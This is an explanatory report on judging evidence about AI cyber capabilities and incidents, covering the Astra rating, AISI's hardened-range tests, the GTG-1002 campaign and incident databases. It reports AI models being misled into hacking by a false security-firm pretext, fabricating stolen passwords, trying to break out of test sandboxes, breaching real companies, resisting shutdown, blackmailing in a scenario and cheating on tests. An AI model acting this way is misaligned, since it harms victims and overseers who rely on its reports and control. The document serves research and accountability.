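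In computer security the complete behaviour is easier to test, because a tester can attack real software on a private machine. Such testing changed one rating from a precaution to a finding within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its safety framework, in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

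A model counts as Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions. One is that, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and turn them into working attacks. The other is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. ("Hardened" means that someone has deliberately made the system difficult to attack.)

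OpenAI had gathered more evidence by September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that evaluation, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

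The word "Critical" appears in both the August rating and the September post. The rating supports the statement "OpenAI could not exclude this capability". The post supports the statement "Astra did these things in OpenAI's tests", which is a demonstration, although OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system. Phrases such as "cannot rule out", "treating the model as" and "approaching the threshold" usually indicate a precaution, and "meets the threshold" indicates a finding.

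### Which safeguards, defenders and starting access did the test have?

OpenAI's evidence came from its own tests. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an outside test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model has to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

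This is a strong result, partly because, unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for the models to find. Security experts had also reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for privileged administration. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The previous landmark, in April, was a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network of about 20 machines. AISI had estimated that this attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

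Twelve successes out of twelve are also evidence of reliability. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably succeeds at least about four times in five on this range, though that estimate applies only under the test conditions.

| Condition | In the Zero Energy test | Left untested |
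| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A version from before release, with cyber safeguards off | The product that the public can use |
| Defenders | Automated protection on the machines, but no security team and no incident response | Avoiding detection and keeping access while people fight back |
| Starting access | No login credentials, but a faulty router let the models reach protected internal services | Breaking in from outside |
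| Network | Small, entirely on the company's own premises, without real users | Cloud services and the clutter of a large organisation |
| Goal | Recovering one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) | Stealing data or causing damage |

The faulty router matters most for claims about breaking into a network. AISI had meant the models to compromise the outer machines first, but the mistake let them skip that step. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation.

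Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access or human partner, and better software around them or a larger budget might have improved their results. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The network's small size gave the models fewer ways in, which made the task harder, but it also left them less to search.

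Reported times and costs need the same care. The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is accurate for the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

The safeguards are the condition that people most often misread. AISI switched them off on purpose, and it states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, "e.g. in public deployment". The results therefore do not show that any subscriber could use the public product to break into a company's network. They are still relevant to the public, because some harmful requests get past the model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a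 model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring stand behind those refusals, but nobody has published a test of the whole protected product against a network like Zero Energy. Multiplying the 12 out of 12 by the 8.5% of requests that got through would not substitute for that test, because an attack that lasts 15 hours involves many requests, and any of them might alert the monitors.

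AISI says its result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the condition about new attacks from start to finish. Irregular, an outside security company that tested the model, gives a reason for caution about that rating. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, since the testers used different targets. How they bear on the rating depends largely on whether a network with no defenders and a misconfigured router counts as "hardened", which OpenAI's threshold doesn't settle.

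Irregular also tested evasion, or avoiding detection, which Zero Energy could not measure because nobody was watching for attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, but Astra scored 100% on network attacks and on finding flaws. Astra's advantage over Sol may therefore be much smaller in a network with alert defenders than AISI's results alone suggest. However, these scores come from one company's set of tasks and don't cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

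A fair statement of the result would be: "With its cyber safeguards off and better starting access than intended, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of a hardened but undefended simulated network in 12 of 12 runs." This capability is at the "demonstrated in a test" stage.

### Does the conclusion follow from the test?

Even when a card names the right version, explains its rating and describes its test conditions, its conclusion can be too broad. OpenAI's post of 1 September is a small example. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that these figures don't describe normal use, but the post doesn't give the number of tests, so the zero is weak evidence. After 20 tests without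 an attempt, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. OpenAI also calls Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best does what people intend. That conclusion covers far more behaviour than respect for security restrictions, which OpenAI said it had especially focused on.

The card for GPT-6 Astra also lacks sample sizes. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave very little detail about OpenAI's internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and omitted even the number of test items. The launch post had put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. With 500 items, the 4.2% figure would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way from chance alone. With 5,000, the margin would be about 0.6 points,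 and a change to 2% would have needed another explanation. Readers can't tell which case applies without knowing the number of items.

Audits of many documents suggest that such gaps are common. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Readers need the last two for these checks. Most of the cards come from small projects, so the study provides little evidence about the long system cards of the largest companies.

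*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve large AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The companies generally had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or named a capability that would make them pause development.

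That omission affects what a card can establish. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. To check that conclusion, an outsider would need to know how much remaining risk OpenAI considers sufficiently small, which test results can't show. The conclusion may be sound, but it is a judgement, and readers should treat it separately from the demonstrations around it.

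Audits are also limited because they mostly measure what a company wrote down. A developer can score well by fully describing poor practices, or lose points by saying little about careful ones. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores disclosures item by item, gives OpenAI zero for not naming its main sources of licensed training data. That score is fair for transparency but has little bearing on whether the model can hack a network. Scores also depend on the choice of criteria, and a company could object that standards from older industries don't suit a technology that changes every few months.

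Developers can answer demands for better evidence by arguing that precaution requires acting before proof, and Astra's history supports this. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" judgement on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. Had it waited for the evidence it published on 1 September, it would have spent more than three weeks handling a model with Critical capabilities under weaker controls. A false alarm would have caused some delay and inconvenience. This argument justifies the safeguards, but a developer can adopt them while stating plainly that it has not demonstrated the capability.

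The second reply, that some details must stay secret, is right about attack code, protocols and test questions. When OpenAI wrote about the two unreported flaws that Astra had found, it was still disclosing them to the software's maintainers, and publishing the details then would have helped attackers. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could do worse harm. Benchmark questions lose their value once models can train on them, which is why Epoch AI has made only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems public. But developers can still report the model version, the number of test items, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on, because this information wouldn't help an attacker much. For the details that must stay secret, a developer can let an outside body such as AISI run the test and publish what it found.

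## How to verify claims about what AI does in real use

An outside body can rerun a test, but nobody can rerun a break-in. The evidence about real use consists of whatever traces the event left, usually on computers belonging to the victim, the attacker or the AI developer, where outsiders can't look. "This is already happening" may therefore be only a claim, even when the speaker sounds like a witness. Four questions help to tell the difference:

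- Which event does the statement refer to? A date, a victim or a case number will do, as long as it picks out one thing that happened.
- Does anyone besides the claimant hold a record of it?
- What did the AI do, and what did people do?
- If the statement contains a rate, what is the denominator?

A statement normally stays in the "claimed" category unless there is an identifiable event and an outside record, however many outlets repeat it. If both exist but nobody can show what the AI did, the attack is established but the AI's part in it is still a claim. Denominators matter only for rates, but people often get them wrong. The publisher of one much-repeated figure for AI's share of ransomware attacks had to withdraw it because of such an error.

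### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using Claude Code to spy on large organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

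The hackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks, and they told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings before the attack went ahead. Claude then collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data, and a person approved what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

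Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, though it thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models.

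The 80 to 90% figure is harder to interpret than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't state the unit. If the unit is requests, a machine will always come out far ahead, because it makes thousands of them while a person makes one decision. The full report also applies the figure to tactical work, while the shorter post applies it to "the campaign", which includes choosing the targets and building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose they spent 300 hours on that, and the attacks themselves then took 90 hours of AI work and 10 of human work. AI's share would be 90% of the tactical work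 and about 23% of the whole. (Those hours are invented.)

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak speed in the shorter post from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is at least a hundred times slower. CyberScoop's article opens by reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets.

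Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) mentions that Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information and that some critics called the report "made up". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it.

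Indicators would have helped confirm that the intrusions took place, but they wouldn't have settled the argument about autonomy, because you can't tell from an address in a victim's log whether a person or a model chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asked for evidence more relevant to autonomy: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to step in. Klein gave part of an answer, saying that Anthropic thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but that the operation still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

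Critics also doubted that Anthropic's account was plausible. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security expert Dan Tentler asked why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with refusals and nonsense. The question was reasonable at the time. In AISI's 2026 tests, later models took over a hardened network, which makes Anthropic's account easier to believe but doesn't confirm it. Critics also pointed to the low success rate, which SC Media put at roughly 10 to 17% by reading "a handful" of successes as three to five. The rate is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets, and Anthropic was banning the group's accounts as it found them.

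Little corroboration has appeared since then. MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods recounts the campaign as fact, but its entry takes every technique from a single source, so it adds no independent evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, but this is again Anthropic's own claim. The newer report does include indicators, and one of its cases, a Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, overlaps with an investigation Microsoft published in July. However, Anthropic cites Microsoft only for how the group stole data and delivered malware, not for what Claude did. No government or victim seems to have publicly confirmed the GTG-1002 intrusions.

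The statement "hackers used Claude in real intrusions" belongs somewhere between claimed and observed in use. Anthropic described its investigation in detail and some outsiders have the indicators, but the public can't match the account to any named victim. The headline stage is therefore claimed, under the rule for thin or disputed records. The statement "AI did 80 to 90% of the work" is also claimed, with no range.

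### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, the evidence for AI-assisted attacks no longer depended on one company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November post. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a 5 December public notice, describes campaigns against organisations worldwide since at least October.

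| Agency | What it counted | What people attribute to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC | No published count | The rise in attacks, through "agentic offensive frameworks" (software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack) |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 breach reports in 16 days, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring | Many of the breaches, on suspicion |
| FBI | No published count of incidents | Campaigns against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement |

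Japan has the best count of unauthorised access, but its evidence about AI is the weakest. Its figures work out at 52 reports a day, compared with fewer than 7 in the spring, so something changed. However, one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file their own reports. The count also doesn't show which intruders used AI. To find that out, someone would have to examine the logs from a sample of the breaches.

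*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about incidents, and that the agency could name the tools, chiefly one called ARTEX. ARTEX was reportedly behind one identifiable incident, a break-in at the European Commission in October. These tools are noisy, which makes them fairly easy to recognise. But the phrase "marked rise" doesn't give the size of the increase. Three weeks earlier, officials had described a surge in newly found software flaws without a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements could be true if attackers had switched to AI tools without attacking more often overall, or if most of the reports arrived in November.

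The NCSC's chief executive said earlier in 2026 that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since the previous October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). A figure for the autumn, with the share of incidents in which responders found an AI framework, would show how large the rise was among serious attacks.

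The FBI lists signs that an attack used AI, including quick decisions, rapid changes to requests that have failed, and the use of newly discovered passwords. Speed alone is poor evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. ARTEX may also leave its name in file names or in the label that software sends with its requests. The name is good evidence that the tool was used, although attackers can change it. The FBI's notice also lists 102 internet addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI warns that some may now belong to harmless users, so even a match needs checking.

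Readers could also misread the notice's term "super intelligence", or SI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI uses it instead of "AI" because an executive order from President Trump directs it to. "SI-enabled" attacks are attacks carried out with the help of AI, and the phrase implies nothing about superhuman ability. Skinner also quotes CISA as having responded to "numerous" attacks that involved automated AI tools, again without a figure.

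ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after GitHub, the code-sharing site, had stopped hosting the program. The figure shows how widely the tool spread, but it isn't a count of attackers, let alone attacks, because some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs.

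This evidence is enough to classify AI-assisted attacks as "observed in use", because agencies in different countries drew on separate reports from victims. Nobody has measured what share of all attacks are AI-assisted. The agencies have also published less detail than Anthropic did in its disputed report about which tasks AI carried out and which people did.

### Products that promise AI

Companies also make claims about real use when they sell a product. The buyer can see that the product exists, but often can't see whether AI does the work or how well. US regulators and prosecutors can demand internal records, so their cases show how such claims compare with the companies' own records.

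In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, penalised two investment advisers over false statements about AI, in its first cases of this kind. One of them, Delphia, had advertised that it used machine learning on its clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had not done this. Delphia had admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. It paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

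The shopping app Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retail site. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, who had put more than $42 million into the company. They alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers overseas placed the orders by hand. Customers would have received their purchases either way, so completed orders were evidence only that the service worked. Only the company's internal records could show whether AI had placed them.

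Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it advertised as 98% accurate. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The company had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing. Advertising 98% accuracy for general-purpose text is the same mistake as applying a benchmark score to tasks outside the benchmark.

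These cases can't show how common false AI claims are. Regulators pick cases they expect to win, and a company that exaggerates moderately will probably never hear from them.

### What monitoring can establish

Developers have to monitor their AI systems after release to know what they do in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that testing before release is not enough. Testers work in controlled settings, models can respond differently to the same input, and real users do things that nobody anticipated. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests.

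Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement taken after a system is at least partly in operation. That covers both planned field studies and incident tracking, so saying that a finding came from monitoring doesn't establish whether a capability was demonstrated in a study or seen in deployed use. They sort monitoring into six categories: function, service reliability, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects on people. Finding no problems in one category is not evidence about the others, since a chatbot can answer every request on time while criminals use it to write malware.

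The report's main contribution is a list of obstacles, drawn from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025. Companies share too little information about incidents, records are scattered across different computer systems, deceptive behaviour is hard to identify, and validated methods are still scarce. The report can help readers judge what a monitoring claim leaves out, but it doesn't set a standard that a company could claim to have met.

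The number of accounts banned for misuse depends heavily on how the misuse is detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. Calculating a rate of misuse from this or any other count of banned accounts would require a denominator, such as the total number of accounts, and an estimate of how much misuse went undetected. Without that estimate, a rise in bans could reflect more misuse or better detection.

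Two detection methods can yield such an estimate if they work independently:

*total cases ≈ cases found by method A × cases found by method B ÷ cases found by both*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automated filters find 600 accounts, investigators find 400, and 200 appear on both lists. The company has found 800 different accounts. The formula gives an estimated total of about 1,200, so the company has missed about 400. If the investigators mostly follow up what the filters flag, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes misuse that neither method could detect.

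Anthropic warns that the case studies in its September 2026 report are its most notable finds, not typical misuse. Martin notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) that security experts largely applauded the report, but that it lacks broader figures on the scale of misuse.

Even complete figures from one developer would cover only its own logs. The developer has the conversations, the victim has its own network records, and neither can reconstruct an attack alone. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that turned out not to work, so an investigator who trusted the conversation logs would have counted thefts that never happened. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no developer has logs. The NCSC names cheap open models as one reason for the autumn's rise, so developers' usage data probably miss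 a good part of it.

### When the evidence has to stay private

Many people who know what happened can't publish it. A victim may face lawsuits, or may still have the intruder in its network. A developer owes its users privacy, and publishing the prompts that got past its safeguards would show others how to bypass them. Demanding more could also lead companies to disclose less. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, observed after Anthropic's September report that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated and disclosed it. He argued that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

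If the record stays private, a statement still counts only as claimed, and the need for secrecy justifies withholding less than it first appears to. Anthropic could have given the number of confirmed intrusions instead of "a handful", and stated the unit in which it measured its 80 to 90%, without identifying a victim or helping an attacker. As with secret test details, an outside body could examine the logs, ideally alongside a victim's records, and publish its findings. Some material can also be published later, once the victims have secured their systems. The indicators in the September 2026 report show that Anthropic could publish more than it had in November 2025, at least for some cases.

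A lack of evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The critics who called the GTG-1002 report "made up" had good grounds to withhold belief, but they had no record showing that the intrusions hadn't happened. A defender who did nothing because of those doubts would have been badly prepared for the following autumn. Most of the precautions were worth taking anyway. The NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and measures such as replacing old passwords are useful however autonomous the attacker is.

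## How to record incidents, including tests that affected real systems

Three collections of AI incidents define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, includes both harm and near harm. In the OECD monitor, the word covers only harm that has occurred. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counts cases in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, whether or not anyone was harmed. The same event can therefore be an incident in one collection, a hazard in another and missing from a third.

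The differences between claimed, demonstrated and deployed capabilities began to matter more in 2026, when models under test affected people who had no part in the tests. The models broke into companies' systems, tried to trick a software maintainer and sent the police a false tip about a killing.

### What the AI Incident Database accepts

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An *issue* is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The database's editors record publicly documented allegations and don't adjudicate every factual claim, so an accusation in a lawsuit can become an entry before a court rules on it.

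In incident titles, editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for an accusation, state an event directly if the company has admitted it, and report a violation as fact once a regulator or court has found one. Anyone who downloads the database and only counts the rows loses this information. Some rows may rest on a complaint with no record that outsiders can inspect, and the behaviour they describe is still only claimed.

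Before they create an incident, editors ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is there an identifiable AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, they consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company's AI project exposes employee data because of badly set access controls, the leak does not qualify for the database.

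"Near harm" applies only when something independent of the AI system stopped a chain of events that could readily have caused harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked as designed.

Atherton and McGregor also say that editors should normally exclude benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing or private drafting. They also exclude proof-of-concept security demonstrations that led to no harm or credible near harm outside the test. PromptLock, the university prototype that ESET found, would be an issue under this rule. The remaining exclusions are speculation and forecasts, general criticism of a product, routine downtime, stories in which AI is only a label or a funding goal, and aggregate claims that nobody can break down into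 identifiable events.

The exclusions are presumptions that depend on how far the consequences spread, not on who was running the system, so a test that harms an outsider can be an incident like any other. That rule is sensible for finding victims, but the word "incident" doesn't show whether the system was in ordinary use, and none of the core fields that editors fill in records this directly. The "deployer" field identifies whoever operated or authorised the system "in the real-world setting". If a laboratory's test reaches the outside world, the laboratory presumably goes in that field, and a reader could easily conclude that a deployed product was to blame.

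### The CSET fields and a faulty definition

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's (CSET) classification scheme for the AI Incident Database fills part of this gap. The database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the scheme's fields. One records whether the system was "deployed or sold to users". Four others record whether the event was a test or demonstration. They separate tests run by developers, producers or researchers from tests run by users, and controlled conditions from operational ones. Two annotators classify each incident independently.

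An annotator can record a system's release status separately from the setting of the event. If an unreleased model damages a live system during a test, for example, the annotator answers "no" to deployment and "yes" to a test in operational conditions.

The definition for developers' tests in operational conditions is wrong. It tells annotators to answer "Yes" if the test took place "in controlled conditions" and "No" if it took place "in controlled or non-operational conditions". Taken literally, the definition gives a controlled test both answers, but a test in operational conditions, which the field is meant to record, gets neither and ends up as "Maybe".

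This is most likely a copying mistake, because the "Yes" clause is identical to the one for controlled tests. Changing "controlled" to "operational" in that clause would fix it. The field for users' tests in controlled conditions has a similar mistake, since it requires a "No" for tests in "controlled or non-controlled conditions", which covers every test.

Many annotators probably went by the question and ignored the definition, and their answers will be sensible. But anyone using these two fields should first compare a sample of the answers with the source reports. The first error is a particular problem because that field is needed for the 2026 cases.

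### The OECD monitor's labels and duplicates

The OECD monitor's AI-written entries carry a notice that they should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry on a well-known set of experiments on shutdown and blackmail has the right label, but some of the reasoning given for it is wrong, as with PromptLock.

The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* describes "research experiments" in which models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 bypassed shutdown commands and threatened engineers with blackmail. The entry is correctly classed as a hazard, because no harm had occurred. However, its explanation attributes the behaviour to the systems' "use and malfunction" and mentions them "threatening operators", although the blackmail took place in a fictional scenario and no real operator was threatened. The entry also lists workers as affected stakeholders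 and psychological harm as a harm type. In a hazard entry these can only be potential harms, but a researcher who filters the collection for psychological harm will get a row that looks like a case of actual harm. The hazard label doesn't convey that the stage is "demonstrated in a test", because it could equally apply to a fault in a product that millions of people use.

Duplicates are a separate problem. The monitor has two entries, both classed as incidents: OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, dated 30 July 2026, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, dated 1 September.

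| | Entry of 30 July | Entry of 1 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems |
| Stated cause | Misconfiguration during cybersecurity testing | Misconfigured test environments |
| Harm types | Human or fundamental rights, reputational | Economic or property, reputational |
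| Task of the AI system | Other | Event or anomaly detection |

They cover the same events. What was new at the end of August was a follow-up post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which recalled the three incidents of 30 July and appeared the day before the second entry. News coverage of that post probably produced the duplicate. Someone who counts entries by month will therefore find a September breach that never happened, and someone who counts by harm type will find the same break-ins under two different headings. (Claude was trying to break into a computer, so "event or anomaly detection" is simply wrong.)

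Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would have added the September coverage to the existing incident as another report. Atherton and McGregor treat a later article, lawsuit or regulator's response as more evidence about the same event.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases. METR scores each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. The cases come from three sources:

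| Source | Incidents | Likely stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | Demonstrated in a test |
| Public documents | 24 | Mostly observed in use |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 | Claimed, unless outsiders can inspect a record |

METR did not assign the stages in the last column. It says only that it believes most of the 24 public cases occurred during real use, and it warns that public descriptions often give very little detail. Twenty-one of the cases come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so much of the use it describes was probably by their own staff or early customers.

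METR leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, so its catalogue excludes the blackmail experiments in the OECD monitor. It does include tests of ability in which the agent cheated. Cheating on a test of programming skill is better evidence of what an agent tends to do when left alone than misbehaviour in a test built to tempt it, where misbehaviour is the expected result of the pressure.

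The 44 cases are a selection, however. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the severity of all the cases, including seven that involved Opus 4.7.

None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs. This is reassuring about those cases but is weak evidence about agents in general, because an agent that concealed its actions well would be missing from the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or chosen not to report much more severe incidents.

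### Two labels for a test that reached outsiders

The 2026 cases are hard to record because people expect a single label to cover both the circumstances in which a behaviour occurred and its consequences for other people. The stage describes only the circumstances, while whether the event was an incident depends on the consequences. Most listeners will take "It was only a test" as a statement about the consequences, though it describes only the circumstances. Someone who says "Deployed AI attacked a company" makes the reverse mistake by inferring ordinary use from the existence of a victim.

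The four cases below belong at "demonstrated in a test", with "live" as the setting in the record of test conditions. They weren't field trials, because nobody had planned a study with the people affected, or ordinary use, because the models were being run only to test them. All four still qualify as incidents under the AI Incident Database's rules.

A break-in at a real company during a test should still be recorded as "demonstrated in a test". Success against a live target is stronger evidence of what the model can do than success on a simulated network like Zero Energy, because a live target has real users and defenders. The record of test conditions should reflect that difference. Moving the case up to "observed in use" would imply that the behaviour had occurred among ordinary users with the usual safeguards on.

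| Case | How the test reached live systems | Release status | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The models got round the isolation | Mainly an internal-only research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | Reduced refusals, production filters off |
| Anthropic and three organisations | A misconfiguration left internet access open | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Production filters and monitoring off, safety training in place |
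| The UK institute's 19 actions | The testers allowed internet access on purpose | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in set-ups that nobody could buy | Developers' cyber filters off |
| The police tip | The testers sent the model to real websites | Haiku 4.5, on sale | Written prohibitions that left a gap |

### OpenAI's evaluation and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. "Observed in use" would then have been a reasonable label, because an AI had apparently attacked a real company. On 20 July OpenAI traced the activity to its own cybersecurity evaluations, and it disclosed this the next day. That moved the incident back to the "demonstrated in a test" stage, although the effect on Hugging Face was the same.

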